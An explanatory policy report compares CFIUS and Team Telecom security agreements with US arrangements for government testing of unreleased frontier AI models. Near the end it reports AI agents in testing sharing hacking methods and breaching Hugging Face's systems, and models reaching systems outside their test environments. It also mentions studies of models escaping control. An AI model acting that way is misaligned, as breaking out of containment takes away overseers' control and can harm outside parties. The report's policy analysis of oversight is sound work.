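# CFIUS and Team Telecom security agreements as a template for government testing of AI models before release

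## The two review bodies, the agreements they sign, and government testing of unreleased AI

The United States government reviews many foreign investments, and many telecommunications carriers with foreign owners, for risks to national security. When officials find a risk, they can try to stop the deal or the license, but they often let the company go ahead in return for written commitments, known as a security agreement. Officials call this approach mitigation. Two interagency bodies negotiate the agreements. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) handles investments, and Team Telecom handles carriers.

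Since 2024 the US government has also signed agreements with AI developers that let government scientists test the developers' most capable models before public release. No federal statute requires developers to allow this testing, so officials have to negotiate for it. CFIUS and Team Telecom have negotiated with companies over security for decades, and their experience offers a comparison for the new agreements.

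### CFIUS

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other voting members are the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or food. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members.

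Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS and the President put conditions on foreign investments and lets the President block them. The law covers mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also covers some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near ports and military bases.

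Most filings are voluntary. A company must file only in certain cases, such as when a foreign government takes a substantial interest in one of those sensitive businesses. Other companies have good reason to file because a deal that CFIUS clears receives a "safe harbor," meaning the government will not reopen it unless the companies gave false information or seriously broke an agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), and the President can still order the buyer to sell.

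Companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. The Director of National Intelligence writes an analysis of the threat in the first 30 days of the review. CFIUS considers that threat together with the business's weak points and how exploiting them would affect national security. Companies have three business days to answer questions from CFIUS, unless they request more time and the Committee agrees.

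If a risk remains after the review, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, as it usually does when a foreign government controls the buyer. In extraordinary circumstances, the Treasury can add 15 days. CFIUS can suspend a deal while it works, but only the President can prohibit one. The President must announce a decision within 15 days after the investigation ends or CFIUS refers the deal, whichever comes first. To prohibit a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might harm national security, and must also find that other laws give too little protection.

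Reviews can last longer than these deadlines suggest. With the Committee's approval, companies can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, companies withdrew 61 of the notices filed that year and refiled 51 of them. In most cases, the Committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted time to consider its terms. The clock also stops when government funding lapses. By the Committee's count, recent lapses stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

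A case can end in clearance, clearance with conditions, abandonment or prohibition, and clearance without conditions is the most common result. In 2025 CFIUS received 140 declarations and 207 notices. Not counting days lost to funding lapses, it cleared 67 percent of the transactions before any investigation began. It cleared 15 notices, about 7 percent, after signing mitigation agreements. Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or they would not accept the ones it proposed, and the President prohibited two.

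Prohibitions are rare over the longer run too. The Congressional Research Service lists 11 since 1990, two of which the government never enforced. The process stops far more deals than presidents prohibit, since seven were dropped over security in 2025 alone. Agreements accumulate because many last for years, and at the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

### Team Telecom

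A carrier needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to provide international service to or from the United States. This permission is called a Section 214 authorization, after the section of the Communications Act that requires it. The FCC assesses whether granting it would serve the public interest, which it considers to include national security and law enforcement.

According to the Department of Justice's Q&A *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*, the FCC's staff are not specialists in espionage, so the agency asks for the views of three departments with that expertise, Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. Officials from these departments make up Team Telecom, which the Attorney General chairs. Besides Section 214 applications, they review undersea cable licenses and requests to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership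 of broadcasters and wireless carriers.

According to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom* page, Team Telecom can raise no objection to an application, recommend that the FCC approve it on condition that the company keeps certain commitments, or recommend that the FCC deny it. The FCC makes the decision.

The White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) sets out the procedure. Team Telecom has 120 days for a first review, starting when the chair considers the applicant's answers complete. If standard conditions would deal with the risk, the case can end there. If not, the officials have 90 more days for a second assessment. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, they vote, and the chair breaks a tie.

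Some transactions need approval from both bodies, which review them independently. CFIUS's approval is more final. It examines a transaction, and its safe harbor lets the companies treat the matter as settled as long as they were truthful and keep their promises. The FCC licenses a continuing service, and Team Telecom can vote to review an existing license again whenever a new risk appears. It can then recommend that the FCC add conditions or revoke the license, so a carrier can lose its license even if it has kept all its promises.

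### How the two regimes developed

- **1975.** President Gerald Ford creates CFIUS by executive order.
- **1988.** Congress passes the Exon-Florio amendment, the origin of Section 721, largely out of concern about Japanese purchases of American defense-related firms.
- **2007.** A company from the United Arab Emirates has tried to buy the commercial operations of six American ports. Congress responds with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which gives the Committee itself a basis in statute.
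- **2018.** The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extends CFIUS's reach to some minority stakes and to land near sensitive sites. Much of the concern behind it is about Chinese investment.
- **2020.** Executive Order 13913 makes Team Telecom a formal committee with deadlines. Its member agencies had advised the FCC informally for more than 20 years, according to the Department of Justice.

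CFIUS operated for 13 years before Congress wrote its review process into law, and Team Telecom had no charter for most of its existence. Team Telecom's position was stronger than this suggests, though, because the FCC could refuse a license the whole time.

### What a security agreement is

A security agreement is a negotiated set of commitments that a company accepts in return for approval. In a hypothetical case, a foreign firm offers to buy an Ohio company that stores medical records for American hospitals. CFIUS worries that the buyer's home government could order the buyer to hand over the records. The Committee could refer the case to the President and recommend a prohibition. Instead, two months into the case, officials from the Treasury and the Justice Department send the buyer a draft agreement that would require it to keep all records on servers in the United States, let only approved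 employees open them, and admit government inspectors. The two sides negotiate the wording for a few weeks and sign. CFIUS then clears the deal, and the Justice Department becomes the monitoring agency, whose staff check that the buyer complies.

The buyer gets the company and the safe harbor. The government gets protection for the records without turning away the investment, but it must monitor the buyer for as long as the agreement lasts, which a prohibition would not require.

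Section 721, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2018), allows CFIUS to "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions, so the Committee can dictate terms if talks fail. Officials can sign an agreement only if they determine that it resolves the security concern. They must consider whether it is likely to be effective and whether they can verify compliance in an appropriate way, monitor the terms and enforce them. They should therefore reject a promise that nobody could check, even if the company is sincere.

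In a Team Telecom agreement, the company makes commitments to the member agencies, and the FCC grants the license on condition that the company keeps them.

The purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel shows how much an agreement can affect whether a deal is allowed. President Biden prohibited the purchase. President Trump had CFIUS review it again and then reversed the order, and the companies signed a national security agreement that gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel. Both the administration and the terms on offer had changed between the two decisions.

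### Testing AI models before release

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In a pre-release evaluation, outside testers examine such a model before its developer makes it public. They try to learn what the model could help someone do, or could do by itself, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold it back.

The developer gives the testers access to the model, often through a connection to the developer's own computers. The testers set the model tasks and score the results. To measure hacking ability, they can put the model on a sealed-off network with flawed software and see whether it finds the flaw and breaks in. To measure the risk that it could help someone make biological weapons, they can give it laboratory problems that normally take a trained specialist to solve. They may also ask for a version with its safeguards switched off, because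 a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased AI models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It focuses on the dangers of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tests for the same dangers and also studies whether models might escape human control, for example by breaking out of the closed environment they run in.

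Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the American office in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A spokesperson said that the two older agreements had been renegotiated. The agreements provide for evaluations before release, further assessments afterward, and joint research. A 2026 executive order and an unpublished government framework now supplement them.

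These agreements serve a different purpose from the one in the Ohio example, in which the buyer of the records company promised to behave in a certain way for years and inspectors checked whether it did. An AI developer that admits testers has mainly promised them access. If the testers find something alarming, somebody still has to decide what the developer must do about it, unless the parties have already settled that in the agreement.

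The legal basis also differs. Section 721 applies when a foreign person invests in an American business, and Section 214 applies to carriers. An American company that releases a model it built itself doesn't need permission under either one. When CFIUS officials send a buyer their draft terms, both sides know that the President can block the deal. CAISI's staff have no comparable statutory power to rely on, although the government can put pressure on a company in other ways. It is unclear how much of what CFIUS and Team Telecom have achieved came from bargaining and how much came from the government's power to refuse. Whether negotiated commitments can replace a legal requirement for AI depends on the answer.

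## What the agreements require and what gives them legal force

CFIUS agreements deal mostly with facts that inspectors can check, such as where a server is located, who has a password and who sits on the board. This is because officials can't see what a foreign owner intends or supervise a company every day.

### The legal test

Under Section 721, CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal only if it determines that no other law deals adequately with the risk and expects the conditions to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

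Officials apply this test before the company has done anything, so it concerns how the terms are designed. An agreement that passes can still fail if the company breaks it or the government stops checking compliance.

CFIUS existed before it had statutory authority for these agreements. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, traces that authority to the 2007 statute. Treasury officials told GAO that CFIUS had previously relied on the government's general power to sign contracts. Companies still had a strong reason to sign, because from 1988 the President could block a foreign purchase.

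CFIUS can also impose conditions when it hasn't cleared a deal. If the companies have already closed the deal, it can impose temporary protections while it finishes its review. If they give up the deal, it can set terms for unwinding it safely. CFIUS adopted measures for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, and only 15 of those cases ended in clearance with an agreement. In two others, the companies had abandoned their deals, but CFIUS still signed agreements with them because some risk remained. For instance, a buyer might already have seen technical documents during the talks.

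### From a risk to a draft

In July 2026 CFIUS published a risk matrix, a chart showing how its staff connect risks to conditions. It has eight categories: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to government sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. For each, it describes the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the American business, the possible consequence and the purpose of mitigation.

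In the Ohio case, the threat is that the buyer's home government could demand the records and the buyer would comply. The vulnerability is that the company holds the records. The consequence might be that a foreign intelligence service learns which American officials have illnesses they want to hide. Officials would choose mitigation terms meant to prevent unauthorized access to the records.

The matrix gives one list of sample measures for all eight categories rather than prescribing measures for each one. CFIUS also reserves the right to propose very different terms or to recommend that the President prohibit the deal. Companies can still use the matrix to see what officials are likely to ask for. Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026) encourages the firm's clients to consult it when they structure deals and negotiate terms.

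A rule that the Treasury issued in November 2024 lets CFIUS give companies as little as three business days to respond to proposed terms, including later revisions, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Buyers and sellers therefore have reason to agree in advance on which terms they would accept. The law firm Reed Smith, in its *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026), advises them to specify in the merger contract which conditions the buyer must accept before it may withdraw from the deal, such as restricting access to source code or letting only US citizens run certain operations.

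### Definitions

An agreement usually begins with definitions, which set the scope of its requirements. If only approved staff may have "access" to patient records, for example, the definition of "access" determines whether the rule covers a foreign engineer who repairs the server but never opens a file. According to Ankura's *Common Causes of CFIUS Agreement Non-Compliance and Enforcement Risk*, officials often draft such terms broadly on purpose, so that a company that reorganizes or buys new software doesn't fall outside the wording while the risk stays the same.

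Ankura, a consulting firm that works as a monitor under these agreements, lists the definitions as a common area of compliance risk. Broad wording protects the government against events nobody foresaw, but it leaves the company to work out what it has promised. It can also make a breach harder to prove, since the company can say it read the wording differently. Agreeing early on written working definitions would help both sides.

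### Data, technology and networks

Many terms restrict access to information. CFIUS's examples from 2025 include limits on sharing intellectual property, trade secrets and technical information. Companies also had to restrict certain systems and facilities to authorized people, keep computer networks separate, and keep certain equipment and operations in the United States.

These terms work together. Storing the Ohio company's records on American servers does little good if an administrator at the parent company can log in from abroad, which access controls are meant to prevent. A separate network also protects against an intruder who breaks into the parent's systems and then tries to reach the subsidiary's.

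Inspectors can test most of this directly. They can visit the data center and ask where the backups are. They can compare the list of approved employees with the accounts on the system, and search the logs for logins by anyone else. A technician can check that the networks are separate by trying to reach the records from a computer at the parent company. The logs are good evidence only if the company can't edit them unnoticed, so a careful inspector would check that too.

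Technology transfer is harder to police because an engineer can explain a manufacturing process in conversation, which no access log would record. Some agreements therefore limit communications between the American business and its foreign investor, or require approval before foreign nationals visit. One agreement that GAO reviewed required the American company to write a policy on what it could share with its foreign acquirer. An inspector can read the visitor log and interview the engineers, but can't confirm that no one disclosed the technology.

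Outside suppliers can also gain access to a company's systems or data. Some agreements therefore require the company to use only authorized vendors, and some require a process for reviewing contracts before a third party gets access. Inspectors check compliance mostly through paperwork, by comparing invoices and active supplier accounts with the approved list.

### People and control of the company

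A foreign owner can usually choose a company's managers and tell them what to do. Agreements address this risk by placing government-approved people inside the company. A security officer handles everyday compliance, such as access lists and training. A security director sits on the board and watches for strategic decisions that would conflict with the agreement.

GAO examined a nonrepresentative sample of 19 agreements and found that 17 required the company to hire people who met specific criteria. One company had 14 days to nominate a security officer. The candidate had to be a U.S. citizen and resident with no other nationality, and be eligible for a Secret clearance. Officials interview the candidates and can reject them.

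These people have an awkward job because the company pays them but the government relies on them. CFIUS expects them to act as they reasonably believe US national security requires, to meet officials without other company representatives present, and to report conflicts with any other position they hold in the company. The private meetings are probably the most useful to an inspector, who can ask whether managers have ignored the officer's advice or kept the officer out of decisions.

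Where the risk is greater, officials can also restrict the owner's control. The Pentagon has long done this through a parallel program for foreign-owned companies that do classified work. *Mitigation Agreements*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, describes two types of agreement that require a board security committee made up of directors with security clearances, including outsiders. The foreign shareholder keeps a representative on the board and a voice in the business but gets no unauthorized access to classified information.

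CFIUS uses similar committees, and in some cases it requires the investor to be completely passive. The investor still owns the shares, but a proxy holder or voting trustee represents it in the company's governance. An inspector can check the appointments, read the board minutes and ask who made particular decisions. Informal pressure is harder to detect, since a manager who wants to please the owner may do what the owner wants without being told.

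### Supply, products and later changes

Some risks concern supply rather than secrets. For example, a buyer might close the only American plant that makes a part for a military aircraft. To guard against this, officials can require the company to keep supplying the government for a set period and to consult it before certain business decisions. Compliance is easy to check because the government is the customer and knows whether the parts arrived.

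A buyer could also let a product's quality slip, or tamper with it. The matrix's sample measures include keeping existing design and production processes and conducting periodic source code reviews and testing. These reviews resemble CAISI's work on AI models more than other CFIUS terms do, because inspectors examine the product itself and not only the company's behavior.

Drafters can't foresee everything a company will do, so many agreements require notice of later changes. Before moving protected data to a new location, for example, a company may have to tell the government and wait for its "non-objection." Officials can stop the move but don't have to formally approve it. A company may also need approval before the foreign investor increases its stake. An inspector can compare the notices with the company's contracts and share register. The U.S. Steel agreement went well beyond this by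 giving the government consent rights over some of the company's decisions.

### Reports, policies and inspections

The remaining terms exist mainly to make the others enforceable. Companies may have to submit annual reports, undergo independent audits, answer officials' questions, and report known or suspected violations. Because a company must report even suspected violations, it cannot excuse a delay by saying that it was still investigating.

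Many agreements leave the detailed security rules to a cybersecurity or communications policy that the company writes after signing. Officials review the policy and can demand changes. Of the 19 agreements in GAO's sample, 11 required specific policies or procedures. Negotiators therefore don't have to settle every technical detail before the deadline, and the company can update its policy as its systems change. But the protections may not be fully working until some time after the agreement is signed. Treasury officials told GAO that violations typically happen in this early period, while companies are still building the policies into their routines.

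GAO found that 16 of the 19 agreements gave the government the right to enter and inspect. Inspectors can then interview ordinary employees as well as executives, to check that the people who are supposed to follow a policy know about it. CFIUS expects companies to train their staff and to have controls that are "operational and measurable."

### Who signs and who checks

Most agreements are confidential, but a few become public because companies that sell shares have to disclose important contracts. One is the 2021 agreement with Momentus, an American space transport company with Russian investors. According to Law Insider's *National Security Agreement* (2021), Momentus signed it, as did the investors, for themselves and for the companies through which they held their interests. The Departments of Defense and the Treasury represented the US government.

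Who signs the agreement matters for enforcement, because if only Momentus had signed, an investor who interfered might not have broken any promise of his own. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Company Momentus Inks National Security Agreement With DOD, Treasury* reported that Momentus also agreed to strengthen its security and to name a CFIUS-approved board member to oversee compliance. In 2024, Momentus announced that it had completed the requirements and that CFIUS had ended the agreement.

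In the Momentus case, the agencies that signed the agreement for the government also monitored it. The Treasury names at least one member agency to monitor each agreement, and since 2019 it has also named itself. The other agency usually leads because it knows the subject. The Defense Department, for example, would be a natural choice for an agreement about aircraft parts. The lead agency deals with the company from day to day, while the Treasury tries to keep practice consistent across the Committee.

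The law also calls for a compliance plan, which is the government's own plan for checking an agreement. The plan should name the agency with primary responsibility and state how, and how often, it will check the company. It should also say whether an outside firm will help and what officials will do if the company doesn't cooperate. Congress added this requirement in 2018. It addresses a weakness in the agreements, since even well-written inspection rights achieve nothing if nobody is responsible for using them.

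The agencies interpreted the requirement differently. GAO found that the Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for each agreement, listing when the company's documents were due. The Treasury kept a tracking list with summary details. Homeland Security officials wrote no separate plans because they thought the agreements and their existing guidance were enough. Justice Department officials understood that the Treasury kept the plans for all the agencies. CFIUS has since reported that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan, but it doesn't publish the plans, so outsiders can't judge how detailed they are.

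### Outside monitors and auditors

Officials can require a company to hire an outside firm to help check compliance. An auditor looks back over a set period and determines whether the company kept its commitments. A monitor works with the company on compliance and reports to the government on an ongoing basis. Eight of the 19 agreements in GAO's sample required an outside firm. In one, the company had to replace certain software, and a monitor made site visits to review the replacement. In another, an auditor had to do an initial audit, and officials could then demand one every year.

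The company pays for the monitor, which lets the government use specialists it couldn't easily hire. A monitor can also watch a company far more closely than officials who visit occasionally. In *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*, Cook, Levesque and Shahid argue that this constant presence and technical knowledge of the industry make monitors a critical part of the system. All three worked for Ankura, which sells monitoring services, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Their argument is still plausible for complicated technical terms, because officials could easily miss something on a short visit.

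A monitoring firm may go easy on the company that pays it. To guard against this, officials can reject the company's choice of firm and comment on the firm's work plan, and some agreements require the firm to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. The incentive remains, because companies may be less likely to nominate a monitor known for being strict. Officials can counter this by rejecting weak nominees, but they need to know enough about the firms to recognize them.

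### What makes a CFIUS agreement binding

The consequences of a breach depend on how serious it is. For a minor violation, officials usually work out a remediation plan with the company, which might include more training or better internal controls. For a serious one, the Committee can impose a fine. If no other remedy is adequate, it can review the deal again, and the President could then order the buyer to sell the business, even years after the purchase.

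The government can also go to court, although it rarely has. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce a presidential order that two Chinese companies, both part of the Suirui group, sell their interests in Jupiter Systems, an American firm. The department described the suit as the first of its kind in federal district court, according to Dechert. The case concerns an order to sell and not an ordinary agreement, but a company deciding whether to keep an expensive agreement will consider what happens to owners who ignore a presidential order.

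### Team Telecom's letters and agreements

Team Telecom uses two main forms of agreement. In a letter of agreement, the carrier lists its commitments to the departments. A network security agreement is a longer contract that the departments also sign, typically used when the carrier's network is larger or more sensitive.

Many of the terms in Team Telecom agreements resemble those in CFIUS agreements, but phone and internet networks also raise a problem for American investigators. With a court order, investigators can obtain a carrier's records and intercept calls. But they may not be able to get records the carrier keeps abroad, and a foreign owner who can see the court orders may learn whom they are watching.

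Team Telecom asks carriers to store records about American customers in the United States, or at least to make them available there. Carriers name a contact in the United States to receive legal requests, and they agree not to hand communications or records to a foreign government without permission. An investigator who serves a court order in a routine case soon finds out whether the carrier can produce the records, but secret disclosure to a foreign government is much harder to detect.

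Carriers also agree to give notice before they change owners, important equipment or the contractors who run their networks. New equipment could let its maker intercept or disrupt traffic, and a contractor abroad might have more control over the network than the carrier's own staff. An inspector can compare the equipment list the carrier submitted with the machines in its racks.

The early letters tended to be short and general. In 2007, for example, the American subsidiary of China Telecom promised to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to communications and records. An inspector would struggle to say when a carrier had broken that promise, because the parties could disagree about what was practicable. Recent letters more often specify lists, deadlines and named contacts. These terms are easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether, for instance, a carrier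 sent its equipment list by the due date. However, a carrier could meet every deadline and still let an unauthorized person into its network.

These promises get most of their force from the FCC, which makes them a condition of the carrier's Section 214 authorization. A carrier that breaches the letter then also breaches its authorization, and the FCC can fine it or end the authorization. The three departments can't impose these penalties themselves, so they have to convince the FCC to act.

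Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC denied or revoked the Section 214 authority of three Chinese state-owned carriers, including China Telecom's American subsidiary. A carrier negotiating with Team Telecom today therefore knows that it may not get a license without an acceptable letter.

### What Executive Order 13913 changed

Before 2020, a carrier could wait for Team Telecom's answer without knowing when it would come or who was responsible for the delay. Executive Order 13913 dealt with both problems by naming a chair and setting the 120-day and 90-day limits. It also required a written risk analysis when officials want conditions beyond the standard ones, and made the Committee responsible for monitoring those conditions.

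The review deadlines are less strict than they look, because the chair decides when the first review period starts. Under the order, the officials agree among themselves which conditions count as standard, and there are no detailed criteria for deciding when a risk is serious enough to refuse a license. Two carriers with similar owners could therefore get different terms, and neither could easily find out why.

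The order also did not provide money. An executive order can assign work to agencies, but Congress decides how much they can spend. Faster reviews and more monitoring both need staff, but only the reviews have deadlines. An agency short of staff will be tempted to meet the deadline for a new application and put off checking an old agreement.

The FCC has moved some of the usual commitments from negotiated agreements into its general rules. In 2020 it adopted a rule requiring applicants to certify that they will make communications and records available for lawful requests and name a contact in the United States. In 2025 it adopted a presumption that it will refuse undersea cable licenses to applicants controlled by foreign adversaries. Officials don't have to negotiate a requirement that applies to everyone, so they can focus on the risks particular to one carrier.

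## How government access to unreleased AI models is arranged, compared term by term

The FCC can refuse a carrier its license, but no federal agency licenses AI models. Officials have instead gained access to unreleased models by signing agreements with individual developers. In 2026 President Trump also issued an executive order, his administration wrote an unpublished framework, and six companies signed a pledge to have their safety controls audited. These arrangements overlap, and some companies take part in one but not another.

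### The testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a memorandum records how two parties intend to work together and often creates no legally enforceable duty.

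According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

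The announcement omitted several terms that a CFIUS lawyer would look for first: a minimum testing time, a definition of "major," and what would happen if a company released a model without offering it to the institute. Without a definition, a developer might upgrade an existing model so that it becomes much better at finding software flaws, yet keep the old name and treat the change as minor. In a CFIUS agreement, the definitions would usually settle whether the upgrade counted as major.

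NIST gave more detail about the testing when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, though they may not have promised to do so every time. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

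The agreements also support testing in classified environments. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to compare its answers with classified information about how such weapons work, which the tester couldn't put on a company's ordinary computers.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of highly capable unreleased models. Developers will evidently hand over models without being legally required to. NIST did not say how many frontier models developers released without government testing, which makes the figure harder to interpret.

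The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST's published aims emphasized safety research and feedback to the companies in 2024, but national security in 2026. The benefits it listed in 2026 included a clearer government understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. NIST still expected developers to improve their products after testing, but described those improvements as voluntary.

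NIST added that the drafters made the agreements flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI. This makes sense because a test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for this year's. But flexible wording also makes a breach harder to prove, as it does in CFIUS agreements.

### The June executive order

The agreements soon had competition from elsewhere in the government. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces to that announcement.

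The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting computer systems, and only one section covers access to frontier models. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models.

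Suppose a developer is about to finish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government select together. One partner might be a power plant operator, whose engineers would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals could attack it with a similar model. The developer would then release the model to the public.

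Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, although news reports have often described them as coming before public release. If the partners had the model to themselves for three weeks, officials could have access 51 days before the public, rather than 30.

However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered officials a single day would still comply with the order. Officials don't have to reach a finding by the end of the period, and the developer can go ahead without one. CFIUS deadlines, by contrast, limit how long the government can take to decide whether a deal may proceed.

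A May 2026 draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, according to a comparison with the signed text in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a company that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead over its rivals. A shorter period gives testers less time to learn how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, so they may underestimate what it can do.

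The order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as an alternative to what it called Biden's "top-down regulatory approach."

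The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that one section, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Later in June the administration used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access.

Some of the order's terms protect the developer by subjecting government access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. CFIUS agreements place the duty to protect information mostly on the company, but under the order officials need to protect the company's information, because anyone who stole a copy of a frontier model could try to remove its safeguards and use it for attacks.

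The order puts other agencies in charge and does not mention CAISI, although a month earlier NIST had described the office as industry's main government contact for testing. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to take down its May announcement soon after posting it, while the White House worked on the order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). CAISI can still contribute because the final text requires officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, a requirement that BGR identified as an addition to the draft.

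### The August framework

On August 3, one weekday after the 60 days ended, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

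The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources who attended the briefings or heard about them. Their accounts are broadly consistent, but a short summary of a legal document can easily leave out an exception or a condition that changes its effect.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.

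This is a large exception. Testing before release is arguably more important for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can still add a safeguard or switch the model off. The exception also covers models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Nolan says worry Washington most. A voluntary framework would probably not have reached those companies anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

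People briefed on the framework said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The executive order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, but the reported definition is broad enough to include other dangers. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might meet the reported definition and fall below the order's threshold. Developers may know more than the public about where the threshold is. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is classified and that officials can share it with developers and researchers when they think it appropriate.

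Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model is the best way to learn what the public will get, since a developer can change a model's behavior considerably in the last weeks of training. But it leaves little time to correct a serious problem. A developer with customers waiting may prefer to add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because retraining the model is slower and more expensive.

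During the review, the model would be stored in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These terms resemble the access controls in a CFIUS agreement, and inspectors could check them in the same way.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model while officials examine it. If so, the framework would affect how a company uses its models internally, a subject that many earlier proposals for AI oversight ignored.

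Internal use of a model can itself be dangerous. In 2026, AI agents involved in OpenAI's testing of an unreleased model shared partial hacking methods with one another and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government review that begins a few weeks before launch could come too late to prevent such an incident.

Nolan reports that an assortment of administration officials will run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. CFIUS also brings together many agencies, but each agreement has a monitoring agency, so the company and Congress both know which agency is responsible. Under the framework, the public knows who decides whether a model is covered but not who is responsible for the review that follows.

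### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page pledge at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

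The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
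3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Unlike the testing agreements and the framework, the Joint Commitment does not give the government access to models. But it applies during training, before the period the framework covers, so it could catch problems that a review just before launch would miss. The language on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

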